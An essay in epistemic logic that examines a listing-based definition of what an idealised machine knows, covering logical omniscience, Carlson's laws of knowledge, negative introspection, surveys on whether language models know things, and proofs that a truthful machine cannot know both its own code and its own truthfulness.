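In the standard formal model, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its information. If φ follows logically from what the agent knows, then φ is true in all of those worlds, so the agent knows φ too. But nobody knows all the consequences of what they know, and this mismatch is called the problem of logical omniscience. Theorem 4 is an objection to the yes-or-no definition only for someone who wants idealised knowers to know all these consequences. Even requiring modus ponens is demanding, because a long proof is just many steps of it, so an agent who knows the axioms and never misses a step knows every theorem.

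Alexander wants to allow for knowers like this, and the word "eventually" in Definition 1 lets him. A machine might respond to the listing command by printing every theorem of PA, but print a particular theorem T only after 10³⁰ years. According to Definition 1, the machine knows T now, even though printing it would take far longer than the current age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

One way to explain this is to distinguish what an agent actively believes from what follows from those beliefs. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, called the first explicit belief and the second implicit belief. In his logic, an agent can explicitly believe ψ and ψ → φ without explicitly believing φ. This is possible because the logic evaluates beliefs in "situations", which can be incomplete or incoherent, instead of the standard model's possible worlds. In an incoherent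 situation, ψ may be both true and false. Its truth supports ψ, and its falsity supports ψ → φ (which means "ψ is false or φ is true"), but nothing has to support φ. Levesque therefore designed his logic to allow the failure that Alexander treats as disqualifying.

The printing machine believes T implicitly but not yet explicitly. Definition 1 matches neither notion, because it covers roughly what a machine would make explicit if it could go on thinking forever. A second machine might hold all the axioms of PA but have no habit of drawing inferences, so it would list only the axioms. T follows from those axioms, but the machine would never list T, so by Definition 1 it does not know T.

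According to a review, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988) emphasizes that the problem of logical omniscience has several sources. An agent may fail to draw a conclusion because it is unaware of a concept. For example, an agent that has never heard of prime numbers has no explicit beliefs about them. It may also lack time or memory. Unlimited time removes the second obstacle, but it removes the first only if the machine eventually considers the missing concept. The machine that prints theorems will consider it, because its search covers every sentence in the language of PA.

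Many philosophers connect knowledge with action, and for them 10³⁰ years is far too long. *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (Soysal, 2023) develops such a view, on which an agent knows what it can easily and correctly compute. For example, Ola has never thought about the number 19,822 but can immediately add 2 to it. On this view, she already knows that 19,822 + 2 = 19,824, since she can act on it as soon as she needs to. But if she would need three weeks of thought to find out that 38,629 is prime, she does not know it yet. Similarly, a baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land does not know where it will land.

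Soysal takes "easily" to mean within a few seconds, though the limit can vary with the context. Ho Ngoc Duc had earlier defined a separate notion of knowledge for each amount of time, so that an agent might know something "within five minutes" but not "within one". He also defined a notion with no time limit, under which an agent knows φ if it can reliably infer φ in some finite time. This is close to what Definition 1 yields for the machine that prints theorems. The machine knows T in Duc's unlimited sense, but not in any timed sense with a limit below 10³⁰ years.

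If Definition 1 set a deadline for listing each sentence, and a program could calculate that deadline from the sentence, no machine could know all the theorems of PA and no falsehoods. With a deadline of an hour, the machine would list only finitely many sentences and miss infinitely many of PA's axioms. A longer deadline could depend on the length of the sentence, allowing, say, 10³⁰ years for every symbol. But a program could decide which sentences meet this deadline by simulating the machine until the time runs out, so the set would be computable and the argument for Theorem 4 would apply again. The same is true of any other deadline that a program can calculate. If Alexander wants machines that know all the theorems of PA and no falsehoods, he has to accept that they know some theorems absurdly long before they list them.

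This assumes that the machine lists theorems it has yet to work out, but Definition 1 also allows a list of only those it has already worked out. Two machines with the same memory and reasoning ability could therefore interpret the request differently. The first includes future theorems and prints T after 10³⁰ years. The second takes "which you know" to mean "which you know now", prints a finite list and stops. Under Definition 1, only the first knows T, although both could prove it in the same time if asked.

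Alexander can accept this result, since he wants to leave the notion of knowledge to the machine. But he also assumes that an AGI uses the word "know" as competently as a casual English speaker does, and casual speakers mostly use it as Soysal describes. They would say that Ola knows what 19,822 + 2 is, but not that she knows a fact that would take her three weeks to discover. A machine that followed this usage, with a limit of a few seconds, would print a finite list, because only finitely many sentences are short enough to read in that time. Its list would lack most of the axioms of PA, which was one of Alexander's two objections to the yes-or-no definition. Under the listing definition, a truthful AGI can know all of PA's theorems, but whether a particular AGI does depends partly on how it understands the word "know".

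In Halpern and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent's algorithm has to finish within one round, a basic unit of activity whose length the modeller chooses. A longer computation is spread over several rounds, so the agent's knowledge can grow while it computes. If the printing machine were such an agent, it would come to know T after 10³⁰ years, which is what most people would say.

### Sentences that never appear and sentences that should go

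The yes-or-no test has a practical advantage over the list. If a machine answers "no" when asked about a sentence, the questioner learns at once that the machine does not know the sentence by the yes-or-no definition. Someone watching a list for a sentence that never appears has to keep waiting, unless they can prove from the machine's code that it never will.

Some claims about a list are even harder to check. A single printed falsehood refutes the claim that a machine lists no falsehoods. But no finite printout can confirm or refute the claim that whenever the machine lists ψ and ψ → φ, it also lists φ, because later pages may contain new premises or the missing conclusion. The failure that Theorem 4 raises as an objection to the yes-or-no definition would show up after three questions, but the same failure in a list could go undetected forever.

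The list is also permanent. If a machine prints φ and later decides that this was a mistake, Definition 1 still counts φ as known, because it has appeared on the list. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a gap in the proof in 1890. A mathematician asked in 1885 to list everything she knew would probably have included the four colour theorem, and would have wanted to cross it out in 1890.

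A yes-or-no test handles this more easily because one can ask again. Halpern and colleagues remark that a knowledge base's local algorithm may sometimes give the wrong answer. They say such an answer expresses a belief, which may change as the knowledge base receives new information.

In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam studied what computers can do if they are allowed to revise their answers. For each question, the program gives a series of answers, "yes" or "no", and may switch between them any finite number of times. Its last answer has to be correct, but the program need not indicate that it is the last. Putnam called the properties that a program can settle in this way trial-and-error predicates. One example is never halting. A program can answer "yes" for each Turing machine, run the machine, and switch to "no" if it halts. The program then changes its answer at most once per machine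 and always ends up with the right one.

One could revise Definition 1 (Alexander does not) so that a machine knows φ if, when given the command, it would at some point list φ and never cross it out. A machine that counts an assumption as knowledge if it will never have to give it up cannot obey Alexander's command, but it could obey one that allows crossing out. The revision has two drawbacks. The set of known sentences might no longer be computably enumerable, so Theorem 2 would fail, and with it the link to theorems about knowers whose knowledge a program can list. Observers could also no longer be certain that the machine knows a sentence when it appears on the list, because the machine might later cross it out. This is the only thing they can learn for certain from the original list, where the machine knows any listed sentence by Definition 1, whatever happens later.

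Alexander can reply that his idealised machine makes no arithmetical mistakes, so it has no reason to cross anything out. That idealisation is reasonable for a machine that lists only what it has proved, but less so for one that relies on testimony or on patterns that have held so far, as people often do.

### Two tests and one word

Researchers in knowledge representation had defined what a machine knows by its answers long before Alexander. They study knowledge bases, which store explicitly represented information separately from the procedures that reason with it. *The Logic of Knowledge Bases (Second Edition)* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022) describes how people tell such a system what it needs to know and expect it to infer the rest. In *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984), Levesque proposed to characterise a knowledge base by what people can ask it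 or tell it, regardless of its internal structure. Alexander has the same motive for refusing to define knowledge as the contents of Memory Bank 35.

In this approach, TELL adds a sentence to what the knowledge base knows, and ASK takes a sentence and returns "yes" or "no". The language includes a K operator, like the one in EA. Motta (2002), in *The logic of knowledge bases*, a review of the first edition of Levesque and Lakemeyer's book, gives the example of a system that knows Mary has a teacher but not who the teacher is. It should answer "yes" if asked whether Mary has a teacher, and "no" if asked whether there is someone it knows to be her teacher. (Motta adds that the book is really about belief, because the system can "know" things that are false.)

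Theorem 3 does not apply to ASK, although ASK looks like the yes-or-no definition. The knowledge base's state of knowledge is a set of possible worlds, and ASK returns "yes" if the sentence is true in all of them. This specifies the correct answer without describing what a machine does, and for a sufficiently expressive language no program can always compute that answer. Engineers therefore have to compromise. Motta describes most solutions as leaning towards either an expressive language, in which an answer may take a long time, or guaranteed answers, in a language that cannot represent many things. Alexander's two definitions divide in a similar way, and the list definition is the one that involves long waits.

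Under ASK, a knowledge base also knows what it does not know. If φ does not follow from what people have told it, the answer to ¬K(φ) is "yes". Few of Alexander's machines could do this. If a machine listed ¬K(φ) for exactly those sentences φ that it would never list, anyone could find out whether it knows φ by waiting for φ or ¬K(φ) to appear. The set of sentences it knows would then be computable, and Theorem 4 would apply.

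There are now several tests for whether a machine knows a sentence, and they disagree. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations scientists use to apply it. Measuring a room with a rod and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so strictly speaking they involve two concepts of length, which ought to have different names. If Bridgman was right, "list-knowing" and "quick-knowing" are also two concepts, each of them exactly what its test detects, and we don't need to choose between listing and answering.

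Critics such as the philosopher Carl Hempel replied that science does not work like this. Mercury and alcohol thermometers involve different operations, but physicists treat both as measuring temperature, and they correct or discard a thermometer whose readings conflict with what else they know about heat. If each instrument defined its own concept, no instrument could be wrong, and physics would need separate laws for mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature.

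Alexander sides with the critics, although he does not mention this debate. He gives quick-knowing its own name, as Bridgman would have wanted, but then calls it a poor notion of idealised knowledge because it clashes with what an AGI should be able to do. He can make that judgement only if he already has some idea of idealised knowledge to compare a test with. Others can judge the listing test in the same way, and someone who thinks of knowledge as a capacity to act will object that, under this test, a machine can know T 10³⁰ years before it can use it. Alexander's best answer is that the theorems he wants to apply to AGIs are about agents who know all the logical consequences of what they know, and a test with a deadline would exclude such agents if they know the axioms of PA and no falsehoods. A timed question is the better test for an engineer who has to predict what a machine will do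 this afternoon.

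## A machine that lists false or lucky sentences

Definition 1 does not require a known sentence to be true. If a machine would list 0 ≠ 0 on request, then by the definition it knows 0 ≠ 0, so factivity fails. The machine also doesn't need a reason for what it lists. If it lists a true sentence by luck, it knows that sentence just as much as a machine that has proved it.

### Four laws as claims about output

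Alexander described a third machine in 2011, besides the know-nothing machine and the machine that lists every formula. It lists exactly the consequences of PA. A program could print any of these three lists, so a deterministic machine could give any of them in reply to the command. Only the machine that lists every formula includes falsehoods. The know-nothing machine avoids them by listing nothing.

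To sort machines like these, Alexander takes four laws of knowledge from the logician Timothy Carlson and translates each into a claim about what a machine would list:

- **E1:** K(φ) whenever φ is valid, which means that φ is true however one interprets the symbols for numbers, operations and knowledge. The machine lists every valid sentence, such as 0 = 0.
- **E2:** K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)). If the machine lists φ → ψ and φ, it also lists ψ.
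- **E3:** K(φ) → φ. Every sentence that the machine lists is true.
- **E4:** K(φ) → K(K(φ)). If the machine lists φ, it also lists K(φ).

The table applies the laws to the three machines of 2011, and to a fourth that is easy to build from the third.

| What the machine lists | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Every sentence | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The consequences of PA | yes | yes | yes | no |
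| The consequences of PA, plus K(φ) for every φ on the list, plus whatever follows from these | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The know-nothing machine satisfies E2, E3 and E4 because these laws only restrict machines that list something. The third machine fails E4 because PA's axioms do not specify what K means. The axioms would still be true if K applied to no sentence, so K(1 + 1 = 2) does not follow from them. The machine therefore lists 1 + 1 = 2 but not K(1 + 1 = 2). For a similar reason, it never lists K(0 ≠ 0) → 0 ≠ 0, so although the machine is truthful, it does not know that it is.

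The fourth machine adds K(φ) only when φ is already on its list, so the sentences it adds are true under Definition 1. An idealised machine can therefore satisfy all four laws without doing anything clever.

According to Alexander, the translated laws depend directly only on the machine's "stimulus-response", not on its knowledge. This is true of E2 and E4, which compare one part of the list with another. But E3 also depends on which sentences are true, and no program can decide that for every sentence of arithmetic. Two machines can work and respond to the command in the same way, yet one can satisfy E3 and the other fail it because of a fact about numbers.

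Philosophers disagree about E4, which they call the KK principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that the principle fits badly with reliabilism, the view that knowledge is, roughly, true belief produced by a reliable process. Someone's beliefs may come from a reliable process they know nothing about, and so they can know something without being able to tell that they know it. The principle also seems to fail in conversation. If a teacher asks her pupils whether they know something, then whether they know that they know it, and so on, each question seems to require a higher standard, and at some point the pupils should stop saying yes.

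The fourth machine avoids this difficulty because it writes K( ) around every sentence it lists, however many K's the sentence already contains. An AGI that used "know" as the pupils do might list 1 + 1 = 2, K(1 + 1 = 2) and K(K(1 + 1 = 2)), but not K(K(K(1 + 1 = 2))). Definition 1 would also apply to this AGI, which would fail E4.

### Two readings of K(1 + 1 = 2)

A machine that lists K(1 + 1 = 2) uses K in its own sense, but an observer who checks the sentence against E3 takes it to mean that the machine would list 1 + 1 = 2.

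If the machine is obedient, Theorem 1 guarantees that the two readings agree. They could disagree if a machine takes "know" to mean "have a proof" and leaves out any equation it considers too trivial to mention. Suppose it has a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 and lists K(1 + 1 = 2) as an interesting fact about itself, but never lists 1 + 1 = 2. Then K(1 + 1 = 2) is true in the machine's sense and false in the observer's. The observer will conclude that the machine fails E3, although it has made no mistake about arithmetic or its own proofs.

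Under the observer's reading, E3 is stricter than it looks. A machine that satisfies E3 must list φ if it lists K(φ), and must never list φ if it lists ¬K(φ).

### Why no machine can list all of its ignorance

E4 has a negative counterpart, ¬K(φ) → K(¬K(φ)), which philosophers call negative introspection. As a claim about output, it means the machine lists ¬K(φ) for every sentence φ it omits.

Negative introspection holds in a common formal model of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* illustrates the model with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. A hen in the yard always clucks, so Zoe knows it is there. A dog would never bark, so she does not know whether there is one, and she knows she does not know. Negative introspection is also easy for a finite database. As *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* points out, a query about a fact that nobody has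 stored gets a negative reply.

A machine that knows enough arithmetic cannot list only truths and also list ¬K(φ) for every φ that it omits. Suppose a machine did this and listed every theorem of PA. A program could then use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any Turing machine M, let H be the PA sentence expressing that M halts. Either H or ¬K(H) must eventually appear on the list, as the comparison with knowledge bases showed, so the program simulates the listing machine until one of them appears.

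1. If H appears, then H is true and M halts.
2. If ¬K(H) appears, M never halts. The machine lists only truths, so it never lists H. If M did halt, PA would prove H, and the machine would list H along with all the other theorems.

Since no program can solve the halting problem, there is no such machine.

All three assumptions are necessary. The machine that lists every sentence satisfies the last two, because it omits nothing. Another machine can satisfy the first and third while knowing no arithmetic. It lists ¬K(φ) whenever it omits φ, and lists nothing else. For example, it omits 0 = 0, so it lists ¬K(0 = 0) and therefore omits ¬K(¬K(0 = 0)). A program can work out the whole list by starting with the shortest sentences. Everything on the list is true, but the list contains only facts about what the machine doesn't know.

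The result also does not prevent a machine that knows arithmetic from reporting some of its ignorance. The fourth machine in the table could add ¬K(0 ≠ 0) to its starting assumptions and still list only truths, but it cannot list every truth of this kind.

Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson proved a closely related theorem long before Alexander's definition. Bacharach and Mongin (1994), in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, summarise it as showing that the knowledge of Turing machines cannot obey negative introspection. Shin and Williamson assumed that a program can list what the machine knows, that the machine draws all logical consequences, and that it knows enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. They found that such machines fit the logic S4, which is based on close counterparts of E1 to E4.

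The failure is more complete if K means "provable in PA" and the machine lists exactly PA's theorems. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof in PA that some sentence is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA has no such proof if it is consistent. The machine therefore cannot list a true report of its ignorance about any sentence.

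Epistemologists had other reasons to reject negative introspection for people. Someone who is confidently wrong about a date does not know the date, and does not know that they don't know it. San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, reports near-unanimous agreement that the principle is false, even among defenders of E4. A weaker version says that if someone does not know φ, it is possible for them to know that they don't. San proves that if knowledge is factive and standard modal logic applies, this version and the matching weakening of E4 together imply both original principles. So anyone who accepts the weakened E4 but rejects negative introspection must also reject its weaker version.

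### A coin toss that happened to be right

E3 excludes machines that list falsehoods, but a machine can satisfy all four laws by luck.

Let G be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, and suppose an engineer has no idea whether G is true. She builds a machine like the fourth one in the table and tosses a coin to choose an extra axiom for it, G for heads or ¬G for tails. The machine lists everything that follows from PA and the extra axiom, adding K as before.

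If the coin picks the true sentence, the machine satisfies E1 to E4, and by Definition 1 it knows that sentence. If the coin picks the false one, the machine still satisfies every law except E3. PA is compatible with either G or ¬G, so neither list contains a contradiction that would reveal which machine lists the true sentence. Both machines are deterministic and work in the same way, so the luck lies in how the engineer built them.

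On the traditional analysis of knowledge, even the lucky machine does not know its extra axiom, because a coin toss does not justify believing it. Reliabilists would agree, since a method that is right half the time is not reliable.

The safety principle, which Williamson uses in his argument against E4, has more trouble with this case. Under this principle, a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Suppose that G is true and the coin landed heads. Arithmetical truths hold in every possible situation, so the belief in G could not have been false, but the machine could easily have gotten ¬G instead. To exclude the lucky machine, the principle has to require that the same method could not easily have produced any false belief, and the coin toss fails that requirement.

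### Knowledge or avowed belief

Definition 1 requires neither truth nor justification, so a critic could say that it defines avowed belief, or what a machine is prepared to claim that it knows, rather than knowledge. Nobody seems to have published this objection to Alexander's paper, but Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) made a similar one about language models. In *Defining Knowledge*, they considered the view that a language model knows whatever it asserts, and replied that this "conflates assertion and true knowledge", and therefore belief and knowledge.

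Fierro and colleagues compared five definitions, tracing each to a philosopher, and asked researchers to rate informal versions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2, and "agreed" means 4 or 5.

| Definition | A model knows a sentence if and only if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | it is true, and the model believes it, believes whatever follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
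| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | it is true, and the model believes it and can justify it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | it is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
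| Predictive accuracy (J. L. Austin) | the model probably has a true belief in it and in its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The researchers recruited the survey's 105 respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half were philosophers and 36% were computer scientists, so the last column reflects the views of only about 38 people. The statements also left out some details of the formal definitions. For example, the one about true belief did not mention that the model has to believe everything that follows.

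This requirement can change whether a model counts as knowing something. When Fierro and colleagues questioned the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, the researchers concluded that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals in the true-belief sense, although it says that they are.

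Alexander's Definition 1 is closest to the knowledge-bank definition, which both groups rejected. In its most extreme form, the knowledge-bank definition counts everything a model outputs as known. Definition 1 is narrower because it counts only what the machine lists when someone asks what it knows. Under it, an AGI does not know that 1 + 1 = 3 just because it writes a story in which a character insists on it. But neither definition requires a sentence to be true to count as known.

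The true-belief definition has trouble excluding the lucky machine. Sartwell thinks true belief is enough for knowledge, and he excludes lucky guesses by arguing that a guess is not a belief, since a belief has to belong to a system of related beliefs. But the lucky machine has the kind of system this requires, because it accepts everything that follows from its extra axiom and nothing that contradicts it. The intellectual-virtue definition, which was the philosophers' favourite, excludes the machine more easily, because the machine got the axiom only through a coin toss.

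Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, so the respondents were not simply unwilling to credit machines with knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists were almost evenly split (31% no, 34% yes). More respondents in both groups thought such models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

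Alexander can partly answer the charge that his definition captures avowed belief rather than knowledge, because he commands the machine to list what it knows, not what it believes. People sometimes use "know" for something false, as with spectators who "knew" that the home team would lose, but *Belief in the Machine* (2024) points out that such uses depend on context or on the past tense. The command is in the present tense and has no such context, so a machine with an ordinary grasp of English should understand it as a request for truths. If the machine also obeys perfectly, every sentence it lists must be true.

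But this defence makes the obedience assumption very strong. A person who is asked to list what she knows will include her mistakes, because she cannot tell them apart from what she really knows. A machine that never lists a mistake has to be infallible about what it knows, as well as willing to follow the command. Alexander does not want to assume that every AGI is like this, since he allows that some may fail E3. If the AGIs that fail E3 are obedient, their own notion of knowledge must allow for falsehoods, and so differs from the everyday one. For those machines, I think the critic is right that the list contains beliefs.

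Alexander answers that the four laws classify AGIs and are not requirements. Some AGIs satisfy E3 and others fail it, and researchers can study both kinds without first settling what knowledge is. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would reject a formal model of knowledge in which something known is false. They would say that a machine that fails E3 has beliefs, some of them false, rather than call it an unusual kind of knower.

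Suppose we added truth to the definition, so that a machine knows φ if it would list φ and φ is true. A machine that lists every sentence would then know every truth of arithmetic, even though it doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. Theorem 2 would also fail, because no program can list exactly those truths. Alexander's approach works better. It keeps Definition 1 and restricts a theorem to machines that satisfy E3, as in the theorem that no such machine can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

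### Asking for a proof of each sentence

Classifying machines by the four laws doesn't distinguish knowledge from luck, since the lucky machine satisfies all four. Mathematicians exclude lucky truths by requiring proofs, so one could revise the definition to say that a machine knows φ only if it would list φ together with a proof that a computer program accepts.

AI systems can now write such proofs for very difficult theorems. In September 2026, an Anthropic model completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, after an earlier version turned out to contain an error (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes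 a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*).

In the Chinese newspaper report *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？*, 张 (2026) writes that dozens of copies of the model worked in parallel for 11 days and proved about 30,000 intermediate results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had started a project to do the same job and expected it to take ten years, said he had been 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof and was now 100% sure. Mathematicians already accepted that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. The new proof added justification, which Definition 1 does not require.

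The reliability of a checked proof depends on the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug that undermined Lean's soundness, and advises readers to run tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. Alexander could set such bugs aside, as he does with arithmetical mistakes. The choice of axioms is a more serious problem, because a checker only confirms that a sentence follows from them.

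Suppose first that the researchers choose the axioms and use those of PA. Theorem 2 still holds, because a program can run the machine, check each proof and print only the sentences whose proofs pass. If PA is true, every known sentence of arithmetic is also true. The engineer's two machines lose their extra axioms, because PA proves neither G nor ¬G. The checker would need an additional rule for K, because PA does not prove K(1 + 1 = 2). It could safely accept K(φ) whenever the machine has listed φ with an accepted proof.

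But this standard excludes too much. Alexander assumes that PA is true, so he must also accept that it is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove this, so no machine could know it under the revised definition, however good its reasons were. A stronger system could prove that PA is consistent, but it could not prove its own consistency. The definition would also no longer match each AGI's own notion of knowledge. An AGI that counts reliable testimony as a source of knowledge would list sentences that it knows in its own sense but cannot prove, and the researchers would have to reject them.

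If each machine instead chooses its own axioms, the machine that lists every sentence can adopt 0 ≠ 0 as an axiom and prove it in one line. The lucky machine can do the same with the sentence selected by the coin toss.

Even a proof from good axioms may justify the reader's belief and not the machine's. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes between a model knowing something about the world and people learning it by using the model. The engineer's machine could pick a theorem of PA by tossing a coin, then attach a proof that played no part in its listing the theorem. Anyone who checked the proof would have a good reason to believe the theorem, but the machine would still be listing it because of the coin toss.

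## A machine that knows its own program

According to a theorem, no suitably idealised machine can know both its own code and that everything it knows is true. An engineer seems to refute this by storing the machine's code on its disk, with a note that everything the machine knows is true. Definition 1 turns this dispute into a question about what the machine would list after reading the note.

### Knowing that there is a number and knowing which

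A claim about a machine's own code needs variables inside K. When Alexander puts numerals, such as S(S(S(0))), in place of free variables, he leaves bound variables alone. If x is 0, y is 1 and z is 3, then

(z > y + x) ∧ ∀xK(z > y + x − x)

becomes

(3 > 1 + 0) ∧ ∀xK(3 > 1 + x − x).

The second half is true of a machine that would list 3 > 1 + 0 − 0, 3 > 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, one sentence for each number.

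The position of K relative to a quantifier changes a formula's meaning. The formula ∀xK(0 + x = x) is true of a machine that lists 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and every other instance, which it can find by calculation. K(∀x(0 + x = x)) is true only if the machine lists the general law, which a machine that only calculates will never do. Similarly, a machine may know that some number has a property without knowing this of any particular number, just as the knowledge base knows that Mary has a teacher but not who the teacher is.

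In Alexander's halting example, ∃x(¬K(φ) ∧ ¬K(¬φ)), the quantifier outside K also binds a variable inside it. For any AGI that lists no falsehoods about halting, one can construct a Turing machine that the AGI lists neither as halting nor as never halting. By Theorem 2, some program prints the numbers of all the Turing machines that the AGI lists as never halting. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a Turing machine M that runs this program and halts if and only if the program prints M's own number. If the AGI listed "M never halts", M would halt and the AGI would have listed a falsehood. So the AGI never lists that sentence, and M runs forever. The AGI doesn't list "M halts" either, because that is false.

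Anyone who has the AGI's code and knows that the AGI is truthful can follow this argument and learn that M never halts. The AGI cannot, because it would then list "M never halts" and make that sentence false. So if it is good at logic and arithmetic, it must lack knowledge of its code or of its truthfulness.

### "I am a machine" and "I know which one"

Let Wₑ be the set of numbers that the eth Turing machine prints. Every computably enumerable set of numbers is Wₑ for some e. The logician William Reinhardt used this fact in the 1980s to express in EA that a knower is a machine:

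∃e∀x(K(φ) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and φ is any formula whose only free variable is x. As Alexander translates it, the numbers n for which the AGI would list φ, with n in place of x, form a computably enumerable set. Theorem 2 makes this true of every AGI, whether or not the AGI has any idea that it is a machine. To express that it knows this, one has to add another K, and there are two places to put it:

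- K(∃e∀x(K(φ) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)), or "I am some machine". Reinhardt called this the strong mechanistic thesis.
- ∃eK(∀x(K(φ) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)), which Carlson glosses as "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one."

Under Definition 1, the first requires the machine to list a sentence stating that a suitable e exists, while the second requires it to list a sentence containing the numeral for a suitable e.

The same formulas appear in an older debate about whether Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) distinguishes three theses about an idealised human mind. The weak thesis is that some Turing machine matches the mind. The strong thesis adds that the mind knows there is such a machine. The "super strong" thesis is that there is a particular machine that the mind knows to be its match.

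Reinhardt showed that the second schema contradicts basic laws of knowledge. He conjectured that the first is compatible with them, and Carlson proved this in 2000. Carlson's proof divides knowledge into stages and relies on deep results about infinite numbers. Alexander's *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) proves a weaker version by elementary means. It shows that a truthful agent can learn that it is truthful and remain so, as long as what it knew before was sufficiently "generic".

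Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, uses a similar notion and proves that "I am a machine" is generic, which roughly means that the claim stays true whatever further axioms a program adds to the machine's knowledge. This is because a machine that learns something new is still a machine, though it may no longer be machine number e. A machine that knows only that it has some code can therefore learn more without giving up that knowledge.

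A machine of the kind Carlson showed to be possible could prove that the halting example applies to itself. It knows that some program prints what it knows about Turing machines that never halt, and it knows that it is truthful. It can therefore follow the argument about M without knowing which Turing machine M is, and list the conclusion that there is a Turing machine for which it does not know whether it halts.

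### Why a machine cannot know both

Alexander's proof from 2011 applies the reasoning about M to a sentence. Every sentence φ has a code number, written ⌜φ⌝, so arithmetic can make claims about sentences. Suppose a machine satisfies E1, E2 and E3 and lists the axioms of PA. Suppose also that, for some fixed number e and for every sentence φ, it lists

- K(φ) → φ, its own truthfulness, and
- K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ, its own code.

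By Gödel's diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves to be equivalent to the claim that D's own number is not in Wₑ. The contradiction then takes seven steps:

1. D ↔ ⌜D⌝ ∉ Wₑ. PA proves this.
2. K(D) ↔ ⌜D⌝ ∈ Wₑ. The machine lists this, and by E3 whatever it lists is true.
3. K(D) ↔ ¬D. This follows from 1 and 2.
4. K(D) → D. This is an instance of E3.
5. D. If D were false, the machine would know D by step 3, and D would be true by step 4.
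6. K(D). The machine lists every premise that steps 1 to 5 use, including its own code and its own truthfulness. By E1 and E2 it also lists what follows from them, so it lists D.
7. ¬D. This follows from 3 and 6, and it contradicts step 5.

Only step 6 requires the machine to know that it is truthful; for the other steps, it is enough that the machine is truthful. Logicians had often summarised the result as "a machine cannot know its own code", but Alexander pointed out that Reinhardt's version also assumed knowledge of truthfulness. Reinhardt didn't list this assumption separately because he required the machine to know the laws of knowledge, which include E3. The proof doesn't use E4, so the dispute over whether people always know that they know doesn't affect it.

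Suppose the engineer's note contains the two families of sentences above, with the correct e, and the machine lists everything that follows from PA and the note. The recursion theorem ensures that some e is still correct after the machine has read the note. The machine derives D as in steps 1 to 5 and lists it, so D's number is in Wₑ. PA can verify any finite run of a program, so the machine also lists ⌜D⌝ ∈ Wₑ, and from step 1 it gets ¬D. From this contradiction it derives and lists every sentence, including 0 ≠ 0. The note is right about the code, but its claim that the machine is truthful has become false because the machine used it as a premise.

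### A truthful machine that does not know it is truthful

If the machine does not have to know that it is truthful, it can know its code. Alexander proved this in the same paper, and Alexander later did so for EA with variables inside K. The construction has three steps:

1. For each number e, write down the axioms of PA, the laws E1, E2 and E4, and the claim "my code is e", in the form K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ. For each axiom A, add K(A), K(K(A)) and so on. Leave out E3.
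2. Write a program that turns any e into a second program, f(e), which prints everything that follows from the axioms for e.
3. For most numbers e, the axioms are mistaken about the code, because program e prints something else. But by the general form of Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an e for which program e and program f(e) print exactly the same sentences. Choose that e.

The machine that lists everything that follows from these axioms then has code e, as the axioms state. If we read K(φ) as "the machine lists φ", we can check that all the axioms are true. Whatever follows from true axioms is true, so the machine satisfies E3 even though E3 is not one of its axioms.

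People can learn from this proof that the machine is truthful, but the machine cannot list every sentence of the form K(φ) → φ. For instance, it cannot list K(D) → D, because it would then derive D. By a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955, it lists K(φ) → φ only if it also lists φ. Since it does not list 0 ≠ 0, it does not list K(0 ≠ 0) → 0 ≠ 0 either, so it never rules out that it knows 0 ≠ 0.

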